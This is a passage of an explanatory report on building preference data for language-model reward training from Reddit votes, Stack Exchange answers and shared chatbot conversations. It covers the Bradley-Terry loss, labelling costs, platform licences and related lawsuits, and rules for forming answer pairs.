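# Reddit votes, Stack Exchange answers and shared chatbot conversations as preference data for language models

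## Why free signals are used in place of paid comparisons

Preference data record which of two answers to the same request is better. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these data in the later stages of training to help turn a model that can continue almost any text into one people can use. Continuing text is not the same as answering a question. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a large model that has not yet gone through these stages receives the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produces the right name, then continues with executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

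The straightforward way to get preference data is to pay people to compare two answers and say which is better. That is expensive, so researchers have looked for judgements that people already made without being paid: upvotes on Reddit, votes and accepted answers on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and chatbot conversations that users shared or allowed a researcher to log. These are *implicit signals*, which people leave for other purposes and researchers later interpret as preferences.

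### From pairs to scores

The basic unit of preference data is the *preference pair*, a prompt with two responses, one marked as better than the other. If the mark comes from someone hired to judge the two responses, the pair is a *paid comparison*. Even when both responses are wrong, a model can learn something from the less wrong one. The format is popular partly because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves, a point Lambert makes in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject.

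A *reward model* is a model trained on preference pairs to give any response a numerical score. Usually it is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. To get from pairs to scores, nearly everyone uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the preferred ("chosen") response, $y_r$ for the other ("rejected") one, and $r$ for the score. The predicted probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ is then

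$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the reward model scores one response 2.4 and the other 1.4. The gap is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that a judge will pick the first response 73% of the time. Scores of 102.4 and 101.4 would give the same 73%, because only the gap matters. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

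Training minimises the *Bradley-Terry loss*, $-\log P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)$, averaged over all the pairs. With a score gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the label agrees with the model's ranking and 1.31 if it disagrees. A pair's effect on the score gap is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave to the labelled winner, which is 0.27 when the label agrees and 0.73 when it disagrees. At this gap, a label that contradicts the model therefore has nearly three times the effect of one that confirms it. This lets the model learn from its mistakes, but it also makes the origin of the labels important. If a joke outscored a correct answer on a forum, that pair enters the average just as a careful judgement would, and its effect grows as the model gets better at spotting correct answers.

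Developers then use the pairs in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and applies the same loss to the language model itself, with the score gap giving way to

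$$\beta\,\big[h(y_c) - h(y_r)\big], \qquad h(y) = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of a response under the model in training and $\pi_0$ is its probability under a frozen copy from before, so $h$ is positive if training has made the response more likely. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the copy.

### What a paid comparison costs

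The price of a paid comparison depends mostly on who does the judging. Lambert puts it, as of 2026, at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars for a single prompt. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, a study from Georgia Tech, assume $1.30. This is a rough estimate that covers only the annotators' labour. They took a 2022 project whose crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, divided that cost by the number of samples, and used the low end of the result.

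Paid comparisons vary widely in price. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, gives a cost of 10 to 70 cents a pair for a team of fewer than twenty trained annotators, who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and finished 2,000 to 3,000 a week. Professionals cost much more. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, a five-minute comparison costs about $33.

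Paid comparisons are also difficult to buy, which the price per pair does not reflect. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. The vendor delivers the data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard much of the early batches. Vendors are short of workers and tend to serve customers with large budgets or famous names first. Their default terms often prohibit the buyer from releasing the data.

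Large developers rarely publish how many comparisons they buy. One exact count is by now an old one: Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) lists 1,418,091 comparisons that Meta collected for its chat models. At $1.30 each that would be $1.8 million, and at $10 each $14 million. Meta gathered them week by week, because a reward model loses accuracy once the responses it has to score stop resembling the ones it learned from, and so each new version of the chat model called for fresh comparisons. (Nobody can order a fresh batch of upvotes on the latest model's answers. This is a real disadvantage of forum data, whatever they cost.)

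Total spending has grown a lot since then, though the available figures combine comparisons with every other kind of human-made training data. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for this work, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of AI models. These figures come from a financial document that The Information reported and 茄子 (2026) relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing power for training the top models. Their method is crude because it compares the revenue of whole labelling companies with the cost of the final training runs of a handful of models, but the estimate would have to be off by a factor of three to reverse the conclusion.

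University groups work at a smaller scale. Banerjee and colleagues compare training data at budgets of $100 to $1,000, which would buy between 76 and 769 human comparisons at their price of $1.30 each, and add a single tier of $13,000 for 10,000 comparisons. One team chose these amounts for a study, so they are weak evidence of what a typical laboratory can spend. Far more preference data is available on the web. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), built from Reddit comments, holds 385,563 pairs. Buying that many at $1.30 each would cost about $500,000, roughly the size of one of Lambert's small contracts.

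Companies that can afford paid comparisons also use free ones. The training data for Llama 2's reward models included 1,038,480 pairs from Stack Exchange and 74,882 from SHP, together more than a third of the total. Meta started training the reward models on public datasets while it was still collecting its own comparisons, then kept the public data in the mixture because it saw no harm from it.

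Price is a weaker argument for using votes in 2026 than it was a few years ago, because language models can now do the judging. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a fully synthetic helpfulness pair, with one model writing the conversation and another choosing the winner, at about one cent. Free votes save little money by comparison, so the remaining argument for them is that they come from people. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, whereas a model's judgements are consistent but have biases that run through the whole dataset. It is doubtful that votes count as human judgements in this sense, since nobody gave the voters instructions, and in Banerjee and colleagues' tests, training on SHP left models below their untrained baseline.

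### What people are doing when they vote, accept or share

A hired annotator has a defined task. Meta's annotators saw two responses, chose one, and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. They followed separate written guidelines for helpfulness and safety. The reward model would later have to make the same judgment they made.

Reddit consists of topic-specific forums, called subreddits, where a user writes a post and others comment underneath. Each comment has an up arrow and a down arrow, and the number beside them is upvotes minus downvotes plus 1. (This report's *net score* leaves off the 1.) Under Reddit's etiquette, users should upvote whatever contributes to the conversation and downvote whatever is off topic, but they can vote for any reason and never have to give one. Voters look at one comment at a time and are not asked to compare it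 with the others, which they may not have read. They can vote for several comments or for none.

The score then affects which comments people see. By default, Reddit sorts comments by "Best", which ranks them by their share of upvotes, adjusted for the number of votes. Readers can instead sort by highest net score, newest, oldest or most controversial. Scores are usually public, although moderators can hide them for the first hours. A comment that does well early therefore tends to sit near the top, where more people can vote on it, usually with its score in view.

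One of SHP's examples shows how much a vote can differ from a comparison. A cook asks how to take raspberries apart down to the individual seeds. One comment suggests Pectinex, an enzyme that breaks down cellulose. Another says that raspberry juice makes a bright stain that fades within weeks, and hopes that "she gets lots of nice photos" of her dress. An annotator told to pick the more helpful response would easily choose the enzyme. A Reddit reader is deciding something closer to whether they are glad a comment is there, and could reasonably upvote both.

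Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites best known for the programming site Stack Overflow, is stricter than Reddit. Its rules discourage chat, and the label on the up arrow tells voters to use it for useful answers. Votes change the writer's public reputation score, and downvoting an answer also takes a point from the voter's own score, which makes people slower to do it. For most of the network's history, new users could not vote until they had earned some reputation. Voters are therefore judging roughly whether an answer is useful for the question asked, and they have at least some experience of the site. But they still judge one answer at a time, and few will have tested the code.

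Separately from the votes, the person who asked a question can mark one answer as *accepted* with a green tick, and may move the tick later or never award it. According to the site's help pages, the tick means that the answer worked for the asker personally, so it is the only one of these signals that reliably comes from someone who had the problem. But it is one person's opinion, often formed before the best answer arrived, and that person did not know the answer when they asked.

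Shared conversations differ from Reddit votes and Stack Exchange answers because they contain no second response to compare with the shared one, so they are not yet preference pairs. ShareGPT, a browser extension that appeared in December 2022, let ChatGPT users upload a whole conversation to a public page with one click. OpenAI added share links to ChatGPT in May 2023, and other chatbots have similar features. Users may think a conversation is worth sharing because the model was brilliant, because it was absurdly wrong, or because a colleague needed the same spreadsheet formula. Researchers have mostly used shared conversations as examples for another model to copy (*imitation training*), or have searched the user's next messages for signs of thanks or annoyance (*follow-up feedback*).

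### How the practice developed

In 2020 researchers at Microsoft released DialogRPT, a set of models trained on 133 million pairs of Reddit comments to predict which reply would draw more upvotes or more responses. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to general-purpose assistants in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They worried that good human feedback would be expensive, so they first trained reward models on data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia, then on a smaller set of deliberate judgements. This sequence is known as *preference pre-training*. The survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that Anthropic's 2022 reward models began the same way.

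Public datasets began to appear in 2023. SHP was released early that year, with a rule about posting times meant to offset the extra time early comments have to collect votes. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, released a Stack Exchange collection of about ten million questions with at least two answers each. In March, a group from Berkeley and other universities introduced Vicuna, a chatbot made by training Meta's LLaMA model on some 70,000 ShareGPT conversations.

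In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team and academic colleagues published WorldPM, which scaled preference pre-training up to 15 million forum pairs and models of 72 billion parameters. Researchers also still use older collections. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) takes preference pairs from four of SHP's subreddits, on academia, baking, engineering and philosophy.

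## Obtaining the data: platform terms, licences and lawsuits

Reddit users own the comments they write, but Reddit hosts them and decides who may download them in bulk. Anyone building a dataset therefore has to consider both the author's permission, because copying text involves copyright, and the platform's, because getting the text usually means accepting its terms. Stack Exchange has long covered the author's permission by requiring contributors to publish under an open licence. Reddit has never required this, and it is now also closing the channel through which Stanford collected SHP.

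### Reddit's open period and its end

For years researchers collected Reddit data without asking permission. Reddit offered a free application programming interface (API), which lets programs request data. A separate project, Pushshift, copied posts and comments and regularly released the whole archive as downloads, or *dumps*. The API lists at most 1,000 posts per subreddit. To get more, Stanford researchers took the 1,000 top-scoring posts in each subreddit and used Reddit's search function to find the 25 posts most similar to each one, which produced up to 7,500 posts per subreddit.

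In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge companies for its API. The Decoder reported that Reddit also rewrote the API terms, which until then had not mentioned machine learning. A new clause prohibits training a model on users' posts "without the express permission of rightsholders". Taken literally, this requires a developer to get permission from the author of every comment. The next month Reddit cut off public access to Pushshift, which now serves only verified moderators.

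Non-commercial use of the API stayed free, up to 100 requests a minute. Commercial use costs about $0.24 per 1,000 requests, according to *Reddit API Pricing in 2026* (2026), a guide from Xpoz, a company that sells its own access to Reddit data. Rebuilding SHP would mean running 18,000 searches to find at most 135,000 posts (18 subreddits, 7,500 posts each), then fetching the comments on those posts. At one request per search and one per post, that is 153,000 requests, which would take about 26 hours on the free tier or cost about $37 at the commercial rate. Paying people to make as many comparisons as SHP contains would cost about $500,000.

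The hard part is getting Reddit's permission. Reddit stopped letting developers register themselves in late 2025, and in August 2026 it announced that it would retire its public API, as Bell (2026) reported in *Old Reddit could be the next casualty of Reddit's war on AI*. It set the dates on 30 September. Reddit would take no new access requests after October, and apps with existing access must register by 12 January 2027 or start losing it. More than 14,000 had registered by early October, according to Rijo (2026) in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*. In March the public API closes to everyone except partners with written agreements. Reddit's replacement, Devvit, hosts apps that run inside Reddit, so it suits moderation bots but not programs that collect comments for use elsewhere.

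Google and OpenAI are the best-known companies with Reddit data deals, and Google's was reportedly worth $60 million. Reddit can sell this access because its users grant it a licence when they post. According to the user agreement, quoted in Redact's *Reddit sells your posts to train AI*, the licence is royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable and sublicensable, and expressly covers training AI models. Smaller customers negotiate individually. Xpoz puts large contracts at $50,000 to $500,000 a year or more, but Reddit publishes no price list and Xpoz has an interest in making licensing from Reddit look expensive.

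Academics have a separate route, Reddit for Researchers, which Reddit is building with OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy-preserving ways to study data. Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* restricts researchers to non-commercial purposes and bars them from training AI models on the data, or sharing it, without approval. The limit on sharing is serious for preference datasets, because other groups cannot check or reuse data they cannot download. OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* reports dozens of participants, studying subjects such as political discourse, health information and the detection of AI-generated text.

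Anyone can still download an archive of Reddit from 2005 to 2025 as a 3.97-terabyte file through Academic Torrents, or query a similar one through a free service called Arctic Shift. But the availability of these archives doesn't mean that Reddit or the users who wrote the posts and comments have agreed to their use.

### The licence note on Stanford Human Preferences

In the licence note on SHP, the Stanford team acknowledges that it scraped Reddit in accordance with the API terms, "without any direct communication or written agreements with Reddit". The team adds that users own their posts, and that the terms gave it only a "non-exclusive, non-transferable, non-sublicensable, and revocable license to copy and display" them.

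The licence in Reddit's API terms is non-sublicensable, so Stanford could not pass its permission on to later users of SHP. It is also revocable, so Reddit could withdraw that permission, and the phrase "copy and display" does not mention training. These limits come from Reddit's API terms, not from the users who wrote the posts, since those users give Reddit a permanent licence that it can pass on to others.

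Someone who downloads SHP today therefore gets no clear permission from either Reddit or the dataset's authors. As evidence of common practice, the note says that Facebook's researchers released ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions and answers, without a licence in 2019, and that Pushshift distributed its dumps the same way. Meta later trained Llama 2's reward models partly on SHP. All this suggests that Reddit tolerated the practice, but it doesn't establish a right to continue it.

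The remaining options are exceptions in copyright law. The United States has fair use, which courts decide case by case. The European Union allows research organisations to mine text they have lawful access to. Both exceptions are better suited to training a model in a laboratory than to republishing hundreds of thousands of complete comments.

Later users of Stanford's SHP dataset never send a request to Reddit's servers, so claims about breaking the API terms or bypassing technical barriers probably fit them less well than they fit the original collector. This is an inference from the kinds of claim Reddit has brought, and no court has ruled on it in Reddit's cases. Stanford last updated SHP on 1 March 2023, before Reddit added its clause on AI training, so anyone who rebuilt the dataset now would lose the advantage of that earlier date.

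### Stack Exchange's open licence

Stack Exchange contributors publish under Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike (CC BY-SA), a standard licence that allows anyone to copy and adapt the text, including for commercial use. The version is 2.5, 3.0 or 4.0, depending on when the author posted. Reusers must credit the author and license any adapted version they publish under the same licence or a compatible one. The permission lasts as long as they meet these conditions, and Stack Exchange cannot revoke it.

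Attribution is inconvenient but manageable in a dataset of millions of answers. Stack Exchange has traditionally asked reusers to link to the original question and to name each author with a link to their profile. A dataset builder therefore has to keep the question's address and the author's identity through every processing step. Hugging Face's collection keeps both. The share-alike condition's requirements for a trained model are much less clear. Courts have not settled whether a reward model counts as an adaptation of the answers it learned from. If it does, its developer would have to release it under CC BY-SA.

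Stack Exchange's data dumps have become harder to get than their licence suggests. The company began releasing full copies of the network's public content in 2009, and from 2014 it put them on the Internet Archive, usually every three months. It stopped in 2023 and resumed after contributors protested. In July 2024 it moved the dumps to its own site, where users must log in and confirm that they will not use the file to train a large language model. The company says it may refuse future downloads to anyone who passes the file on for that purpose.

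Stack Exchange asks people who download the file to promise not to train language models on it, even though CC BY-SA permits that use. The promise probably applies only to the download service, while the text itself remains under the licence. Someone who gets the same answers from another person's copy has made no promise to Stack Exchange and still has the licence. A company that logs in, ticks the box and trains on the file anyway is in a worse position because it has broken its promise, even if it hasn't infringed copyright.

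Stack Exchange also sells access and announced agreements with Google in February 2024 and OpenAI in May 2024. The text was already free to reuse, so these customers are paying mainly for a current, well-structured feed and a good relationship with Stack Exchange.

### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in San Francisco Superior Court on 4 June 2025. It alleges that Anthropic's bots scraped users' posts to train Claude, and it brings five claims under California law:

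- breach of contract, because Reddit's user agreement forbids commercial scraping;
- unjust enrichment, or profiting unfairly at Reddit's expense;
- trespass to chattels, which here means interfering with Reddit's servers;
- tortious interference with the contract between Reddit and its users, which includes promises about their privacy;
- unfair competition.

Reddit's claims against Anthropic do not include copyright infringement. The lawyer Vivek Jayaram, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court (2)*, thinks Reddit left it out because infringement would be harder to prove. The omission also deprives Anthropic of its most obvious defence, fair use, which applies to copyright claims but not to breach of contract.

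Anthropic replied that this is a copyright case and that Reddit's "mere labels" could not change that. In July 2025 it moved the suit to federal court, relying on a rule that the federal Copyright Act displaces state-law claims equivalent to copyright. The rule applies when the material is the kind of thing copyright covers and the state-law right is equivalent to one that copyright gives. A claim is not displaced if it depends on an extra element that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying.

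In an order entered on 30 March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson agreed with Anthropic that Reddit's posts are the kind of work copyright covers, but agreed with Reddit that every claim had an extra element. The contract claim, for example, rests on "contractual restrictions on the method and purpose of access", and the interference claim on users' privacy. She sent the case back to San Francisco. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* (2026) goes through her reasoning claim by claim.

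The remand decides only which court hears the case. Thompson wrote that the court "finds" Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement, but Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, points out that such statements rest on Reddit's allegations. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer likewise called the contract "an allegation of a bargain", though he agreed with the judge that the user agreement allows bots on the site and prohibits scraping. As of late September 2026, Anthropic had not yet had to answer the allegations on the merits.

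### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

Reddit filed its second suit in federal court in New York in October 2025, over Reddit text that the defendants allegedly took from Google. The defendants are Perplexity, which runs a search engine that answers questions with AI, and three scraping companies, including SerpApi, which sells a tool that lets programs read Google's search results. Reddit alleges in its complaint that the three scraping companies opened almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025 (Techdirt, *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet*, 2025).

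Reddit's main claims rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted work. Google uses a system called SearchGuard to keep bots out of its results pages, and Reddit alleges that SerpApi's tool gets past it by imitating human visitors. In its motion to dismiss, Perplexity (2026) argued that it had not circumvented anything and that neither Reddit nor its users had any authority over Google's system. It also argued that Reddit does not hold the copyright in the "vast majority" of the content, as Weld (2026) reported in *Perplexity Pushes Bid To Toss Reddit Data-Scraping Claims*.

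Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case go ahead on 31 July 2026, in a ruling summarised in Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). At this stage a judge assumes the complaint's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they support a legal claim. Engelmayer held that the statute lets "any person injured" sue, not just copyright holders. He also rejected the argument that SearchGuard doesn't control access because people can read the same pages freely, comparing SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents. He dismissed a separate DMCA claim about tools for copying, and he dismissed the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims because he held that the Copyright Act displaces them. Thompson had reached the opposite conclusion on claims with the same names in California, so the outcome of a state-law claim against a scraper may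 depend a good deal on where the platform files it and exactly what it alleges.

Two other rulings help show what the DMCA might prohibit. In December 2025 another New York federal judge, Sidney Stein, held that ignoring robots.txt, the file in which a website's operator asks bots to stay away, does not violate the DMCA's rule on circumvention (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*). A scraper may therefore be safe under this law if it only disregards a request, but not if it defeats a barrier. In July 2026 a California judge dismissed Google's own DMCA suit against SerpApi but left Google free to refile. Engelmayer distinguished that case because Google had not set out the terms of its licences, whereas Reddit had described specific restrictions and duties to protect its content.

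The New York case was still ongoing in November 2026, when Perplexity gave up trying to hire a law firm that had previously represented Reddit. The case has limited direct relevance to preference data, because preference pairs need whole comments with their scores and posting times, and search snippets are a poor source of these. But the same legal theory could apply to anyone who gets past a bot-detection system to collect such comments.

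### Control, payment and the open web

Reddit's case for charging is partly financial. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said in 2023 that Reddit did not need to give its value away to some of the world's largest companies. The company also argues that licences protect users, because a contract can oblige a partner to respect their choices, including the choice to delete a post. Someone who writes about addiction or infertility may do so only because they can take the post down later, and Engelmayer gave weight to the allegation that scraping undermines this ability. A static dump has no way to remove posts that users later delete. This is Reddit's strongest argument for contracts, although a free API with an enforced deletion rule could serve the same purpose.

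Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt, thinks Reddit is charging for access to something it does not own. Users keep the copyright in their posts and Reddit holds a licence to use them, which in his view does not entitle it to sue over other people's copyrights. He also worries that a rule protecting Reddit from Perplexity could be used against search engines and archives, which depend on programs reading public pages. SerpApi's chief executive, Julien Khaleghy, makes the same point about ownership in PR Newswire (2026), though his company benefits if it is right.

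Engelmayer's ruling weakens the ownership argument as a legal defence, at least for now. It does less to answer the complaint about fairness, because the licence users give Reddit is royalty-free and gives them no claim to a share of what Google pays. The critics also have a strong case about who loses access. After March 2027, companies with contracts will keep their access, while a doctoral student who wants to test a new way of correcting for popularity will need Reddit's approval or an old dump. Stack Exchange is less restrictive because it sells a convenient feed but the text stays under an open licence.

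For someone starting in December 2026, the position is roughly this:

| Source | Permission needed | What may be republished |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's public API | Existing approval from Reddit, which runs out in March 2027; the 2023 terms also require rightsholders' permission for AI training | No general right to republish posts |
| Reddit for Researchers | Acceptance by Reddit, for non-commercial research; separate approval to train AI models | Data only with Reddit's approval |
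| Paid Reddit licence | A written contract | Whatever the contract allows |
| SHP and old Reddit dumps | No clear permission from Reddit or the authors; users fall back on copyright exceptions | No clear right to republish full comments |
| Stack Exchange posts | CC BY-SA is enough for the text; the official dump also requires a promise not to train language models | Text and adapted versions, with attribution and under a compatible licence |
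| Shared chatbot conversations | The users' consent, and compliance with the chatbot provider's terms | Depends on the licence of the particular collection |

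## Turning votes and accepted answers into preference pairs

A downloaded forum thread contains a question, several answers and a vote count for each answer, but no preference pairs. Whoever builds the dataset has to decide which of two answers counts as preferred, and which comparisons to leave out because the votes are poor evidence. Published rules differ, so two answers can tie under one rule while one is clearly preferred under another.

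### Stack Exchange: votes plus the accepted answer

Askell and colleagues gave every Stack Exchange answer a score $s$ that combines its votes with the asker's choice:

$$s = \begin{cases}\operatorname{round}\big(\log_2(1+u)\big) + a & \text{if } u \ge 0\\ -1 & \text{if } u < 0\end{cases}$$

Here $u$ is the answer's net score, and $a$ is 1 for the accepted answer and 0 for any other. (They call $u$ the number of upvotes, but it can be negative, so they must mean upvotes minus downvotes.) From each question they sampled two answers with different values of $s$ and marked the one with the higher $s$ as preferred. They skipped questions where every answer tied. This gave them 5.8 million training pairs.

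Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the votes adds about one point to $s$. Rounding then puts answers into bands: 5 to 10 votes give 3 points, 11 to 21 give 4, and 22 to 44 give 5. Two unaccepted answers in the same band tie, so the formula has a built-in minimum margin that grows with the number of votes. The edges of the bands are arbitrary, though, so an answer with 11 votes scores higher than one with 10 but ties with one that has 21.

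Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used a simpler rule. They scored each answer by subtracting downvotes from upvotes and adding one if it was accepted, then sampled two answers with different scores from each question. They did not require a minimum difference or control for when the answers appeared. Many questions still dropped out because most have only one answer and many answers have no votes, which left about 15 million pairs.

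Suppose the asker accepted an answer with 7 votes, and another answer has 15. Under Askell and colleagues' formula, the accepted answer gets $\log_2 8 + 1 = 4$ points and the other gets $\log_2 16 = 4$, so they tie and don't form a pair. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, the totals are 8 and 15, so the unaccepted answer is preferred.

The two formulas give different weight to the asker's acceptance of an answer. In the first, acceptance counts about as much as doubling the answer's votes, so an unaccepted answer needs at least 181 votes to match an accepted one with 100. In the second, acceptance always counts as one extra vote, which makes little difference on a popular question. A builder who mainly cares whether a fix worked for the asker has a reason to prefer the first formula.

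Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired* contains pairs of answers in which one is rated higher than the other, with at most ten pairs per question. It was made from the company's larger Stack Exchange collection by converting the web formatting to Markdown, among other processing. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, a tutorial for its training library, trains a reward model on 100,000 such pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and tests it on another 50,000.

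### Reddit: raw scores, time windows and the timestamp rule

For Reddit, Askell and colleagues sampled two comment chains from each post, identical except for the last comment, and labeled the chain whose last comment had more upvotes as preferred. They removed deleted comments and bots and kept only subreddits they thought had good data, which left 1.1 million training pairs. Their list includes askscience and explainlikeimfive, but also Showerthoughts and WritingPrompts, where a high score has little to do with answering a question correctly.

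Raw scores favor early comments, which have more time to collect votes. Gao, Zhang and colleagues had already tried to limit this problem when they trained the DialogRPT models, described in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (2020). They compared two replies only if both answered the same comment or post and appeared within an hour of each other. The winner also had to lead by a minimum margin in both votes and percentile rank. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes could be used only as the loser.

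Stanford replaced the time window with the timestamp rule: a higher-scored comment counts as preferred only if it appeared no earlier than the other. SHP also applies these filters:

- The post must have a score of at least 10, and each comment a score of at least 2. (These are Reddit's displayed scores, which start at 1.)
- The post must be a text post from before 2023 that its author never edited and that Reddit does not mark as adult content.
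- Neither comment may come from a moderator, a deleted account or the person who wrote the post. The post itself may not come from a moderator or a deleted account.
- Only direct replies to the post count, and the team collected at most 50 comments per post.

The 18 subreddits each had at least 100,000 subscribers. The team looked for subreddits where people post questions or requests, readers value helpful answers, and answers have some objective basis. For example, askscience meets these criteria but AskAmericans doesn't.

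SHP's documentation states the timestamp rule backwards in one place, and anyone who reimplements the rule from that version will collect the comparisons it is supposed to exclude. Under the list of selection criteria, comment A beats comment B if "A was written no later than B" and has the higher score. The introduction to the same page gives the opposite condition, and the data match the introduction. Each pair's `seconds_difference` field, which records how many seconds after the losing comment the winning one appeared, is never negative.

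Suppose a post passes all the filters and has four direct replies. Comment A appeared at 10:00 and has a score of 60, B at 10:20 with 12, C at 11:00 with 30, and D at 13:00 with 1. No two scores are equal, so raw scores give six possible pairs.

| Pair by raw score | Scores | When the winner appeared | Gao and colleagues' one-hour window | Stanford's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60, 12 | 20 minutes earlier | Keep | Drop |
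| A over C | 60, 30 | 1 hour earlier | Keep | Drop |
| A over D | 60, 1 | 3 hours earlier | Drop | Drop |
| B over D | 12, 1 | 2 hours 40 minutes earlier | Drop | Drop |
| C over B | 30, 12 | 40 minutes later | Keep | Keep |
| C over D | 30, 1 | 2 hours earlier | Drop | Drop |

The one-hour window keeps three pairs, assuming the leads are large enough. Stanford's rules keep only C over B, with a score ratio of 30/12 = 2.5 and a `seconds_difference` of 2,400. D fails two of these rules because its score is below 2 and every comment that outscored it came earlier.

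Comment A has twice as many points as any other, but it can't win a pair under the timestamp rule because it was posted first. In every pair the rule produces, the preferred comment is the newer one, unless both have exactly the same timestamp. The rule therefore throws away some excellent early answers. Some of A's lead may come from its head start, but the scores alone can't show how much.

Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* extends the dataset to Stack Exchange and to more subreddits. It has 4.8 million preferences in 129 subject areas, more than twelve times as many as the original. It keeps the timestamp rule but has looser filters for Stack Exchange, where the question needs a score of only 5 and an answer may have any score except zero. The team allows negative scores because, in its view, they usually mean that a Stack Exchange answer is wrong rather than abusive, which makes the answer useful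 as the losing half of a pair.

SHP-2's selection criteria don't include whether an answer was accepted. In the earlier example, the answer with 15 votes would be preferred to the accepted answer with 7 if it was posted later. If it was posted first, the two would not form a pair.

To prepare the pairs, Stanford expanded subreddit abbreviations, so that "CMV" became "Change my view that", and removed link addresses while keeping the link text. It also randomised which comment came first in each record. Otherwise, a model that reads both comments together could learn to pick whichever position usually held the winner. When a pair is too long for the model, Stanford advises shortening the question and leaving the comments whole. This makes sense, because a shortened comment is no longer the text that people voted on.

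### Limits per post and the test split

A post with $n$ comments can produce up to $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Ten comments give at most 45 pairs and fifty give at most 1,225. Most posts have few comments and a small number have very many, so the busiest posts can dominate the training loss. Stanford's limit of 50 comments reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a post that produced all 1,225 pairs would count as much as 245 posts with five pairs each. In practice, the other filters keep the number of pairs per post far lower.

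Stanford therefore suggests capping the pairs from each post as well. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) used a cap of five for SHP, and Hugging Face uses ten for Stack Exchange. Askell and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each sampled two answers per question, which gives every question the same influence. A low cap discards fewer independent judgements than pairs, because the pairs from one post reuse the same comments. A model can also easily memorise these repeated comments, so Stanford recommends only one pass through the training data.

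The test set has to contain different posts from the training set, not just different pairs. Suppose comment A has a higher raw score than comments B and C on the same post, and a builder puts "A over B" in the training set and "A over C" in the test set. A reward model that has only memorised A as a winner will get the test pair right without having learned anything about good answers.

Stanford avoided this by dividing the posts in each subreddit 90/5/5 into training, validation and test sets. Some posts have more pairs than others, so the pairs divided in slightly different proportions, with 348,718 for training, 18,436 for validation and 18,409 for testing. Gao and colleagues also separated the sets by date, training on Reddit data from 2011 and 2012 and testing on data from 2013, so they tested whether the patterns still held a year later.

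Hugging Face shuffled *StackExchange Paired* globally, so anyone who sets aside the last 10% of the pairs for testing will almost certainly have the same questions in both the training and test sets. Splitting by question before shuffling avoids this.

### How large a margin to require

A comment with 31 points may have beaten one with 30 only because of who happened to be online. One response is to require a minimum score margin, but the two main pieces of evidence conflict on whether this helps.

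Stanford researchers trained the language model FLAN-T5-xl on pairs from askculinary, a cooking subreddit. One version used only pairs with a score ratio of at least 2, and at most five pairs per post. On test pairs with a ratio below 3.5, it was more accurate than a version trained without these limits, despite training on fewer pairs. The team saw "no real downsides" at higher ratios.

Wang and colleagues divided Stack Exchange pairs into four buckets by the difference in votes, trained on each bucket separately and compared the results on five benchmarks. PPE-Human uses chatbot users' choices, while PPE-Objective uses answers that researchers could check for correctness. RMB relies mainly on GPT-4's judgements, which people verified. RewardBench and RM-Bench cover chat, reasoning or coding, and safety, and include responses with deliberate flaws. The figures are percentages of pairs that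 the model ranked correctly.

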